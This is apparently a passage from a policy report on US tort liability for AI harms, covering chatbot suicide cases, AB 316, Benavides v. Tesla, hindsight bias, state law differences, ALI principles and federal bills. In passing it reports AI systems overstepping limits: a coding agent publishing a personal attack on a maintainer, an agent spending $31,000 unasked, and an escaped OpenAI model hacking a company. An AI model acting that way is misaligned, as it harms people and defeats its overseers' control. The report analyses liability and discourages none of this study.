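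Nobody outside the companies knows which example is closer to the truth. A malfunction doctrine would give developers a strong reason to reveal their failure rates when those rates are low. The doctrine would work best for repeated failures, such as a chatbot that encourages the same user over several weeks, because monitoring should have given the developer more than one chance to intervene.

### Suicide and other human choices

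Plaintiffs who prove breach must still prove causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence claims in such cases will depend on causation and the facts of each case. JURIST reports that Setzer was already struggling with his mental health when the chatbot allegedly encouraged him, while his mother says his severe decline followed his use of the app. Had the case gone to trial, the jury would have had to decide whether he would have died even without the chatbot.

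Chat logs are unusually good evidence of what happened. Habib's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions. But logs cannot show what someone would have done without the chatbot, and they leave out other events in the person's life. A log in which the chatbot raises the idea of suicide is much stronger evidence of causation than one in which it fails to talk a user out of an existing plan.

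Plaintiffs must also establish proximate cause. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate choice that broke the causal chain between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They made exceptions where the defendant had custody of the person, as a jail or hospital might, or where its carelessness had caused the mental illness that led to the suicide. The Shamblin family's claim that ChatGPT caused their son's illness could fit the second exception, which would be harder to apply to someone who was already seriously ill. But many courts now put more weight on whether the suicide was foreseeable, and developers can hardly deny knowing that some users are suicidal, especially after so many lawsuits.

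A murder results from the choice of someone other than the victim, who may never have used the chatbot. Adams had no chance to ignore what ChatGPT allegedly told her son. If a jury believes that it strengthened his delusion about her, her estate has a good argument that violence against her was a foreseeable result. The argument is weaker if a killer had already decided to act and got only information from the chatbot that he could easily have found elsewhere.

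### AI agents and California's AB 316

An AI agent may take many steps that neither the user nor the developer chose. A developer might therefore argue that the agent, like an independent person, was the real cause of the harm. California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a suit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law still lets defendants contest causation and foreseeability, or blame someone else's carelessness. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to tidy its computer system, and the agent deletes a patient's allergy record. The patient then has a severe reaction to a drug. The developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. But it could argue that the hospital ignored the developer's instructions and gave the agent too much access, or that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem.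 The patient would still need to prove that the developer was careless.

AB 316 also does not tell courts how to divide responsibility between developers and users. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its work. According to Yao, the agent's operator had reportedly let it write blog posts with little instruction and did not review this one before it was published. Yao accepts that developers can foresee this kind of misbehavior, but doubts that foreseeability alone is enough to decide how to divide blame between the developer and the operator.

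Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log to find where it departed from the task its user had authorized. They could then apply rules from similar human relationships, such as the rule that employers are usually not liable when workers act for their own purposes. Yao also suggests that a reasonable agent should check its limits, disclose its uncertainty, confirm important steps and keep records. The Davos case supports this, since asking the user before spending $31,000 would have taken almost no effort.

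Ramakrishnan objects to judging an AI system as if it were an employee. A user might tell one chatbot that she is suicidal and, a week later, get dangerous information from another chatbot on the same website. If the second chatbot had no record of the earlier conversation, it may have behaved reasonably. But the company could perhaps have connected the two, and Ramakrishnan thinks courts should ask whether it was careless not to. This is the better approach for frontier developers because they can change how the whole system works. Yao's use of logs would still help a court see where a safeguard might have prevented the harm.

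Even a dramatic failure by an agent might not lead to liability. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that repeatedly breaks into a company's database without damaging anything, but leaves the company with a large bill for investigating the break-ins. Tort law generally gives no remedy for that kind of loss. The company hacked by OpenAI's escaped model in July 2026 might also be unable to recover such costs unless it could show damage to its property or rely on another law.

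### The state attorneys general

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Florida had sued in June, and its attorney general also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026). Courts in nine states may therefore consider many of the same allegations.

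In the eight October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. Bernard and Hendrix report that the alleged harms include suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice, delusions and poor tax advice. The states also say that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and released new models after too little testing. The states use the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the number of suits shows how widespread the political concern is but adds little independent evidence.

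A state could win by showing that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT's safety, without showing that it was negligent. The court may then not need to decide which safeguards a reasonable developer would have used. The suits could still help injured people indirectly, since documents about safety testing made public in one case may be useful in others.

### How far these cases are from catastrophe

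Nearly all the private suits concern one or two victims and a conversation that lawyers can read. The Florida State shooting is the closest to a large-scale attack, but it is far below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries that New York and Illinois use to define a catastrophe. The relevant precautions also differ, so a ruling on how chatbots should respond to suicidal teenagers would give courts little guidance on how to test a model for knowledge of biological weapons or protect its weights from theft.

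Some of this law would apply to an AI-assisted attack. The victim would face OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to prevent a stranger's crime, and would need better evidence of carelessness than Walters had. But a negligence claim requires an injury, which is a more basic problem for people who want a court to act before a catastrophe. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are cautious about whether anyone could sue in time.

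Iowa's suit comes closest to addressing these larger risks because it includes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. All eight states cite the company's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A ruling on Iowa's testing claim could be the first to consider how a frontier developer should test a model that might escape its control, though Iowa would first have to show that its law covers such testing.

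## Why litigation sets standards late

The first suits against AI companies have not yet produced a jury verdict on reasonable care. Tort law is usually this slow because suits take years and most settle. Even a verdict can leave it unclear what the defendant should have done differently. Critics therefore think courts are poorly suited to setting standards for AI. Defenders of litigation reply that companies become more careful as soon as they expect to be sued.

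### One claim from crash to appeal

*Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida case about Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, is a useful comparison because Autopilot, like a chatbot, depends on software that its maker keeps changing. The table shows what other carmakers could learn from each stage of the case.

| Date | What happened | What other carmakers could learn |
|---|---|---|
| April 25, 2019 | The crash | Nothing yet about the law |
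| April 22, 2021 | The victim's estate sued | Which faults the plaintiffs alleged |
| June 26, 2025 | The judge let the main claims go to trial | Which design choices a jury could find defective |
| August 1, 2025 | The jury found Tesla partly responsible | That Tesla had to pay, but not for which fault |
| February 2026 | The judge upheld the verdict | That the evidence was strong enough |
| July 2026 | Business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla's appeal | Nothing until the appeals court rules |

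The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit, and had reached 62 mph when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alert or brake.

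Benavides Leon's estate sued almost two years later. Other companies can learn from a complaint what they might be sued for, but it has no legal authority. A ruling on an early request to dismiss, like the one in *Garcia*, may establish that a company could owe a duty of care without defining what the duty requires.

The two sides next exchange evidence, which often reveals the most useful information about precautions. In three months of owning the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. An engineer at another company could learn a lot from these facts, but such evidence usually stays private unless someone files it in court or presents it at trial.

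The judge's order of June 2025 was probably the most informative document for other carmakers, but it came more than six years after the crash. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the order allowed a jury to find Autopilot defective because drivers could use it on roads it was not designed to handle. People had raised the same concern after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016. A cautious carmaker could respond by limiting its own system to suitable roads. But the judge decided only that a jury *could* find a defect, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

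### Settlements leave no ruling

The vast majority of civil cases settle before trial. A settlement is a contract in which the defendant typically pays and the plaintiff drops the claim, usually without an admission of fault. The judge no longer has to decide who was right, so other companies have no ruling to follow. The parties also often keep the amount secret.

*Benavides* could have ended in a settlement, but Tesla rejected a $60 million offer before trial, according to Electrek (2026). The victim's sister, Neima Benavides, said afterward that the family "never agreed to settle" (The Indiana Lawyer, *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*). McGee settled with the plaintiffs, so he was not a defendant at the trial.

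Settlements also affect which cases produce rulings. A company facing many similar suits can settle those it expects to lose and take the others to trial, so the resulting rulings may make its conduct look more acceptable than it was. Lawyers and insurers can still learn from settlement amounts roughly what a type of injury costs, but not which precaution would have prevented it.

### A verdict does not name the precaution

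The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

These numbers do not show what Tesla did wrong. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla should have:

- prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
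- monitored drivers' attention more effectively, such as with a camera
- made the car brake automatically for hazards outside its lane
- given better warnings

The jury could have accepted any or all of these four arguments. Which ones it accepted matters to other carmakers because the precautions differ. A carmaker could improve its warnings fairly cheaply, but automatic braking for objects beside the road might make cars stop for hazards that aren't there.

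Even Tesla and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports its appeal, describe the verdict differently. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that nothing showed which of the four theories the jury had accepted, so the verdict could not stand if any of them lacked support. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) states that the jury agreed with the plaintiffs about all three missing technologies.

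A judge can reduce this problem by asking jurors specific questions, such as whether the lack of a driver-monitoring camera made the car defective. More specific answers in *Benavides* would still have had limited value for negligence law, because the plaintiffs' main claims were for strict products liability. On those claims, the jury had to decide whether the car was defective, not whether Tesla had been careless.

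Appeals are more likely than trials to produce a rule that other courts must follow. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. It will mostly consider whether the judge made legal errors and whether a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict, so it could uphold the verdict without deciding which precaution Tesla should have taken.

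An appeal can also clarify how to prove a defect without showing engineers how to build a safer product. A modified Ford Mustang exploded in 2017, and in 2026, nine years later, a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford. Rabb (2026) reports in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* that the decision preserved a legal presumption that helps plaintiffs prove a defect.

Some older cases were faster and clearer. Hand's opinion about the tugs without working radios came four years after the storm, and *Carroll Towing* came three years after the barge sank. Judges decided the facts in both cases and had to explain their reasoning. Using juries in most injury cases has other advantages, but it makes the standard harder to identify.

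### Six years in frontier AI

The *Benavides* crash happened two months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few plausible paragraphs. By the time of the verdict in August 2025, OpenAI had released GPT-3 and GPT-4, and it released GPT-5 six days later. A verdict that month on GPT-2's safeguards would have been of little use to anyone building GPT-5.

Florida law required the jury to judge the Model S by the state of the art when Tesla made it. This is fair to the manufacturer, but it meant that the 2025 verdict was about 2019 technology. The verdict still had some practical value because many 2019 cars were still on the road. AI companies replace their models much faster. For example, GPT-4o, which the Shamblin family blames for their son's death, was ChatGPT's main model for only about fifteen months.

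The Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025. If their case takes as long from filing to verdict as *Benavides* did, a jury will decide it in December 2029, though it may well move faster. A ruling could still be useful then if it concerns a practice that outlasts the model. Whether a company should act on repeated signs that a user is suicidal will probably still matter in 2029, so a ruling on that would be more useful than one on how many test conversations OpenAI should have run on GPT-4o.

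### Judging a risk after the accident

A late decision also means that jurors know the accident happened, which the defendant did not know when it acted. That knowledge tends to make the accident seem more predictable than it was, an effect called hindsight bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much hindsight affects judgments of negligence. They asked 76 Stanford undergraduates to consider whether a city should pay someone to operate a drawbridge during the winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could raise the bridge if ice or debris blocked the river. A flood would cause $1 million in damage, so the operator was worth the cost only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

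Each student listened to a recording of about 30 minutes with slides. One group heard a planning meeting held before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. A second group heard a trial held after the city had not hired one and the river had flooded a bakery. The witnesses gave essentially the same evidence in both versions, and the judge told the second group to consider only what the city could have known when it decided. A third group heard the same trial, but the judge also warned them about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently.

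| Group | Share who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|
| Before the flood | 24% (6 of 25) |
| After the flood | 57.7% (15 of 26) |
| After the flood, with the warning | 56% (14 of 25) |

Most students who knew about the flood found the city negligent for a choice that about three-quarters of the first group had considered reasonable, and the judge's warning made almost no difference.

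The experiment was small and differed from a real trial. The students did not deliberate as a jury, and nobody told them that the plaintiff had to prove the case. A trial, unlike a planning meeting, may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge these limits but note that earlier studies had found hindsight bias in many groups, including surgeons and other physicians.

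Later experiments have generally found the same effect, and it tends to be larger when the outcome is more severe. There is some disagreement about whether jury instructions can reduce the bias. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin 2022) found a "pre-jury instruction" promising. Peters's figures on malpractice trials suggest that real juries can also be lenient.

*Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues, however, that outcomes can be legitimate evidence of how risky a decision was, and that courts treat this evidence inconsistently. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, for an average of 10%. A flood in the first winter is three times as likely at 15% as at 5%, so if one occurs, the juror should now think 15% is three times as likely as 5% to be the true figure. That raises the juror's average estimate to 12.5%, which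 is enough to justify hiring the operator.

This juror has reasoned correctly about the river, but would be wrong to hold the new estimate against the city, which had to decide before the flood. Jurors will find it especially hard to separate the two questions in frontier AI cases, because experts are so uncertain about many of the risks that a single accident could teach them a great deal. Jurors would then have to ignore what everyone had just learned.

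### How tort law absorbed earlier technologies

Courts were also slow to decide how carefully companies had to design cars. People often sued early drivers whose cars frightened horses, hence the title of Kyle Graham's 2012 study of tort law and innovation, *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*. Carmakers could learn little from those rulings about how to protect people in a crash.

In 1916, New York's highest court held in *MacPherson v. Buick* that a carmaker owed a duty of care to people who had not bought the car directly from it. It took until 1968 for a federal appeals court to hold, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, that a carmaker must take reasonable care to design a car that protects people in a collision. The plaintiff in *Larsen* said that a head-on crash had pushed the steering mechanism into his head. Another federal appeals court had rejected such a duty two years earlier.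 Congress passed a law providing for federal car safety standards before *Larsen* was decided.

New technologies can also change the basic rules of liability. In *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* (2018), Donald Gifford connects steam locomotives and other machinery to the rise of negligence law in the nineteenth century. If he is right, the rules courts now apply to AI are partly a response to those machines, and AI could change them again.

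This history supports the claim that courts are slow to reach the most important design questions. It doesn't show that courts never reach them, or that an expert body would have reached them sooner. Cars became common long before courts settled these questions, so legal uncertainty did not keep them off the market.

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball observes that the law limited liability for many successful innovations, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media. Software companies have also protected themselves with contracts that disclaim liability. Ball expects these protections to weaken for AI, because courts "move slowly" but "do move". His examples suggest that limiting liability can help an industry grow, but we do not know how those industries would have developed without the limits.

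### Fathom's criticism of litigation

Fathom, an organization where Ball is a fellow, argues that litigation is badly suited to setting standards for AI. Fathom has an interest in that conclusion because it sponsored SB 813, a 2025 California bill that would have had state-approved private bodies certify AI developers.

Fathom's two main complaints are that courts decide what reasonable care required only after someone has been injured, and that the judges and jurors who decide lack technical expertise. It asks readers to imagine a juror deciding whether an AI company chose reasonable tests and safeguards ten years earlier, when the field was new. Fathom thinks the technology will have changed so much by then that companies are unlikely to learn from the verdict what they should do. It accepts that reasonable care could be an excellent way to govern AI, and wants injured people to still be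 able to take their cases to court. But it also wants experts to update the standard continually, so that companies know in advance what it requires.

The ten-year delay is longer than in *Benavides*, where the verdict came after a little more than six years, but the Ford case took almost that long. Fathom's point about expertise is weaker. Jurors can rely on expert witnesses, whom the judge has screened. How much risk a company may impose on strangers is also partly a moral question, on which engineers have no special authority. The studies of surgeons and physicians also suggest that expertise does not prevent hindsight bias, so a panel of AI engineers reviewing a disaster might make the same mistake as a jury.

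### Deterrence before any ruling

Tort law can influence companies even if courts never announce a precise standard. Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that companies that expect to pay for the harm they cause will look for ways to prevent it. They know more about their own systems than a regulator does, and they have a reason to act on risks that no regulator has thought of.

Weil also thinks disagreement about AI makes liability useful. Before a legislature or an expert body can write a rule, its members have to agree roughly on how large the risks are and how much safety is worth paying for. A court can wait and see what harm occurs, so a developer pays little if its model proves safe and more if it proves dangerous. People who disagree completely about the dangers of AI can therefore support the same liability rule.

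Companies sometimes act long before a verdict. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within weeks of the Raine family's suit. The suit was probably one reason, but OpenAI was also facing public criticism, so it is hard to tell how much the prospect of damages mattered.

However, Weil's argument is strongest for strict liability, which he prefers. A developer facing strict liability only has to estimate the harm its model will cause. Under negligence, it must also predict what a jury will consider reasonable. Weil expects courts in negligence cases to ask mainly whether companies used well-established safety practices, not whether they should have built a particular system.

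The safeguard in the earlier example costs $20 million a year and avoids $30 million of expected loss, so a reasonable developer would buy it. But suppose a developer would have to pay only for the harm the safeguard would have prevented, and it sees only a 50% chance that a jury would find it negligent for leaving the safeguard out. It would then expect to pay $15 million a year in damages, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it would have a financial reason to leave it out. At an 80% chance, it would expect to pay $24 million and would buy the safeguard.

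Uncertainty can also make a developer too cautious. In the less effective version of the example, the safeguard still costs $20 million but avoids only $10 million of a $50 million expected loss, so leaving it out is reasonable. A jury affected by hindsight might disagree. If the jury also couldn't tell whether the safeguard would have prevented the disaster, it might make the developer pay for the whole loss. A developer that saw a 50% chance of this would expect to pay $25 million a year, so it would buy the $20 million safeguard even though the safeguard isn't worth its cost. Kamin and Rachlinski predict this kind of overspending when courts consistently overestimate past risks.

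Fathom is therefore right that the lack of a clear standard is a problem, even if liability does change how companies behave. The problem is probably minor for obvious precautions, such as not training a chatbot to encourage suicide, because any developer can predict how a jury would react. It is much more serious for technical choices on which experts disagree, such as how long to test a model for hacking abilities. A verdict on those choices will probably come too late to help the people who have to make them.

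A standard written in advance would avoid hindsight bias, but its drafters would have to agree about the risk, and Weil thinks that agreement is missing. They could also underestimate the risk. Kamin and Rachlinski note that people may do this when a danger has not yet occurred, so the students who saw no need for a bridge operator before the flood were not necessarily right.

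## Why rulings differ from state to state

Each state's highest court has the last word on that state's common law, so the United States has no single tort standard. Even a prompt, clear ruling on a model's safeguards would usually settle the law in only one state. A developer can owe large damages for a careless decision in one state and nothing for the same decision in another. Scholars and members of Congress are trying to make state law on AI more uniform, but so far they have produced only drafts and bills.

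### Erie and the end of a national common law

For almost a century, federal courts applied a national common law to many disputes. That ended with *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938). Harry Tompkins was walking beside a railroad track in Pennsylvania at night when something sticking out from a passing train, apparently an open door, struck him. He lost an arm and sued in a federal court in New York. The railroad argued that Pennsylvania's courts would treat him as a trespasser, to whom it owed very little care. The federal court applied a more generous general rule, and the jury awarded him $30,000.

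The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that "there is no federal general common law", so a federal court must apply some state's law to an ordinary tort claim. Plaintiffs could no longer get a different rule by choosing federal over state court. But under the decision, differences between states' laws remain unless the states or Congress remove them.

If a state's highest court has not answered a question of state law, a federal judge must either predict its answer, as Judge Conway did in *Garcia*, or, in most states, refer the question to that court.

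The US Supreme Court cannot correct a state court's reading of that state's tort law, but it makes the final decision on federal defenses. If it held that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, it would limit tort claims in every state.

### One wrong answer in three states

Suppose an online clinic builds a medicine checker on a frontier model. The checker gives three patients, one each in California, Florida and North Carolina, incorrect advice that they can safely take two drugs together. Each patient loses $1 million in medical bills and earnings.

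Each patient sues for negligence. All three juries find the developer 50% at fault for skipping a test, the clinic 30% at fault for switching off a filter, and the patient 20% at fault for ignoring on-screen advice to ask a pharmacist. The clinic is bankrupt and uninsured.

| State | Effect of the patient's own fault | Who bears the clinic's share | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Reduces the award by 20% | The developer | $800,000 |
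| Florida | Reduces the award by 20% | The patient | $500,000 |
| North Carolina | Defeats the claim | The patient | Nothing |

California makes each careless defendant liable for all the patient's financial losses, after a reduction for the patient's own fault, but only for its own share of the pain and suffering. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of all damages. North Carolina is one of the few states that still follow contributory negligence, under which a plaintiff who was even slightly careless usually recovers nothing. The patient there might still win by showing that the developer was grossly negligent.

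The juries in this example agree about what reasonable care required. In practice, states also differ on products liability and on how to prove a breach, such as how much weight a statutory violation carries. North Carolina's legislature has ruled out strict liability in product cases, so a decision that chatbots are products would help a plaintiff less there than in California.

These differences can affect safety as well as compensation. Suppose the skipped test would have cost $1.5 million and prevented all three injuries, which cost $3 million in total. The test was worth running, but a developer that correctly predicted the three outcomes would expect to pay only $1.3 million, so it would save money by skipping the test. If California's rules applied in all three states, the developer would expect to pay $2.4 million and would have a financial reason to run the test.

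### Choosing which state's law governs

The North Carolina patient would prefer California's law. If the developer has its headquarters in California, she can sue it there, but a California court will not automatically apply California law. It must first follow its choice-of-law rules, which determine which state's law governs a dispute connected to several states.

States also have different rules for deciding which state's law applies to a case. North Carolina applies the law of the place where the injury happened. Florida and many other states apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which in injury cases is usually the state where the injury happened. California courts apply the law of the state whose policies would suffer more if the court ignored them.

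In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), a man who had moved to California became ill decades after he was exposed to asbestos in Oklahoma. California's highest court applied an Oklahoma time limit that favored the defendant. The developer would cite this case to argue for North Carolina law. The patient could reply that the developer skipped the test in California, whereas the exposure in *McCann* took place in Oklahoma. It is hard to predict who would win, and up to $800,000 is at stake for her.

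Moving a case to federal court would not avoid the differences between states. Since *Klaxon v. Stentor* (1941), federal courts have used the choice-of-law rules of the state where they sit. A developer can choose a state's law in its terms of service, but a victim who has never used the model has not agreed to those terms.

### What consolidating the suits does

When many people sue over similar injuries, courts often put one judge in charge of the cases. In federal multidistrict litigation, a panel of seven judges can send related suits from around the country to a single judge, who manages them until trial. California has a similar procedure for suits in its own courts, which is how the ChatGPT cases came before Judge Schulman in San Francisco.

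Consolidation mainly lets the cases share evidence and a schedule. OpenAI can hand over its safety documents once, and an engineer can testify once before trial instead of dozens of times. The judge can also decide for all the cases whether an expert's method is reliable. The parties may then hold a few test trials to learn how juries react, although the verdicts do not bind the other plaintiffs.

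A federal judge with cases from thirty states may have to apply the tort law of all thirty. Judge Schulman could face this problem even in a California proceeding, because one of the families is Lebanese and OpenAI could argue that Lebanese law governs their claim.

Judges overseeing separate consolidated proceedings can also disagree with each other. In the social media cases, for example, the state and federal judges took different approaches to whether the apps are products. Federal cases are supposed to return to their original courts for trial, but very few do because most settle or fail first. Those plaintiffs therefore often get no ruling on a state's law beyond one federal judge's prediction of it.

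### The American Law Institute's AI principles

If many courts chose to follow the same text, the law could become more uniform without new legislation. This happened after the American Law Institute published Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts in 1965. Most states adopted its rule that commercial sellers are strictly liable for defective products, though North Carolina did not.

The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* is a more recent project. Its reporters, who write the drafts, are Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ramakrishnan, whose defense of negligence is discussed throughout this report. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. For now, it therefore will not help people whose losses are purely financial or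 emotional.

The ALI chose to write "principles" because there are too few AI cases to restate. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, a spring 2026 interview, Geistfeld says the reporters apply existing tort rules, and the reasons behind them, to typical AI accidents and work out what result the law requires. They use the format of a Restatement, with short rules followed by comments and notes. Geistfeld says they do not invent the rules they would like, because courts would then have no reason to defer to the ALI.

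One planned section would require anyone who distributes, provides or releases an AI model to take reasonable care. The amount of care required depends on what each company controls. For example, only the developer can choose the data for a base model's initial training, but a company that builds a service on the model may be better able to watch how people use it. The reporters have postponed addressing the liability of users.

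Some of the hardest questions remain open. Geistfeld says the advisers were lukewarm about the first attempt to separate AI products from services, so the reporters rewrote it. Geistfeld also suggests that courts might hold an AI agent that deals with people online to the standard of a reasonable human. Ramakrishnan has objected to judging AI systems as if they were employees, so the two reporters may have to settle this between themselves.

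The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* has about sixty advisers. Participants include lawyers and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, along with judges, plaintiffs' lawyers and scholars such as Choi, Sharkey, Sharma and Zipursky. Developers can contribute technical knowledge, but they are also likely defendants and will want rules that limit their liability. Geistfeld acknowledges that a one-sided text would have less influence.

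The Council of the American Law Institute (ALI) approved the start of the project in October 2024, and the ALI scheduled a meeting about a preliminary draft for October 30, 2026. Once the reporters are satisfied with a draft, the Council and then the members must approve it. As of early December, neither appears to have approved any of the text. Geistfeld expects the whole project to take "easily a decade". That is slow even for the ALI, which spent seven years on its Restatement on tort remedies, according to Bernabe (2026), in *ALI approves the "Restatement of the Law Third, Torts"*.

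But Geistfeld predicts that courts will cite preliminary drafts, so the project could influence cases well before then. This seems likely, because judges facing a new question with little precedent will welcome careful analysis. A draft is still only persuasive authority, and its wording may change after a court relies on it.

### A faster statement in England

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on the same subject on July 7, 2026. The taskforce has government support and is chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). It set up a group to work on the question in December 2024, according to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

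Like the ALI's project, the taskforce's statement applies existing law to AI and does not propose reforms. It isn't legally binding, but Whittaker notes that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. The taskforce had an easier job than the ALI because it described the law of one jurisdiction, England and Wales, while the ALI has to persuade courts in fifty states, some of which already disagree.

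The taskforce is cautious about holding developers liable for what others do with their models. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, a consultation draft stated that a developer would rarely be responsible for someone else's deliberate misuse, and that merely knowing people could misuse a general-purpose model would not make the developer liable. The final version is largely unchanged, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). The taskforce's position is probably more favorable to developers than the law in many American states, where liability for a user's crime often depends on whether the developer could have foreseen it.

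The standard of care can be imprecise even under a single national law. In its draft, the taskforce described a developer's liability for physical harm as highly dependent on the facts. It expected courts to rely on expert evidence and industry guidance, much as American juries would.

### How federal law can displace tort claims

Congress could create a uniform rule by preempting state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute overrides any conflicting state rule. Congress can also specify which state rules a statute displaces. Both kinds of preemption can apply to state common law as well as state statutes.

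The wording of a federal statute can determine whether it blocks state tort suits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during a patient's heart procedure. Federal regulators had approved the catheter, and a federal statute barred states from imposing additional safety "requirements" on such devices. The Supreme Court held that "requirements" included the duties that juries enforce in tort suits, so the patient's negligence claim failed. A federal AI law that barred state "requirements" for frontier models might have the same effect, even if nobody in Congress had mentioned lawsuits.

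A clause that preserves tort claims may not protect them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiff argued that her 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag. The federal statute stated that meeting federal standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court still rejected her claim, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices. If a federal AI law deliberately let developers choose their own safeguards, a developer could cite *Geier* against a plaintiff who argued that it had chosen badly.

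### The bills in Congress

Several federal proposals would affect AI liability, but none had become law as of early December 2026. The current Congress ends in early January, so members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is the most direct attempt at a national liability rule. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. The Act would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states give victims stronger protection, so the law could still vary above a national minimum.

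The SAFE AI Act would do something similar within a much broader system of regulation. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and then a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the final text does not require proof of carelessness, the company whose database OpenAI's escaped model hacked would have a much better claim than it does under negligence law. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

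Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers, and *Politico* published it in October. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois but leave child safety laws and some others in place. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After critics objected, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

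Under the leaked version, an injured person could perhaps still sue for compensation, because awarding damages is different from suspending a model. But plaintiffs could no longer cite a violation of the three state laws to help prove negligence, and Illinois could not require the audits that might reveal a skipped test. New federal duties could replace some of this evidence, depending on what they required.

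Support for preempting state AI laws seems to have weakened during 2026. In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding these laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that combined a federal duty of care with an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By December, Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three main frontier AI bills in Congress would preempt stronger state laws.

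Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. States could also make their laws more alike without Congress by passing similar statutes. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model state bill that would treat frontier models as products and allow courts to hold several companies jointly liable for the same harm. If Florida adopted it, the patient there might recover the bankrupt clinic's share from the developer, as the Californian does.

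### Whether the states should agree

Brandeis, who wrote the *Erie* opinion, also popularized the idea that states can be laboratories for new policies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* applies this idea to AI statutes and finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while more modest ones that resemble existing industry practice have become law.

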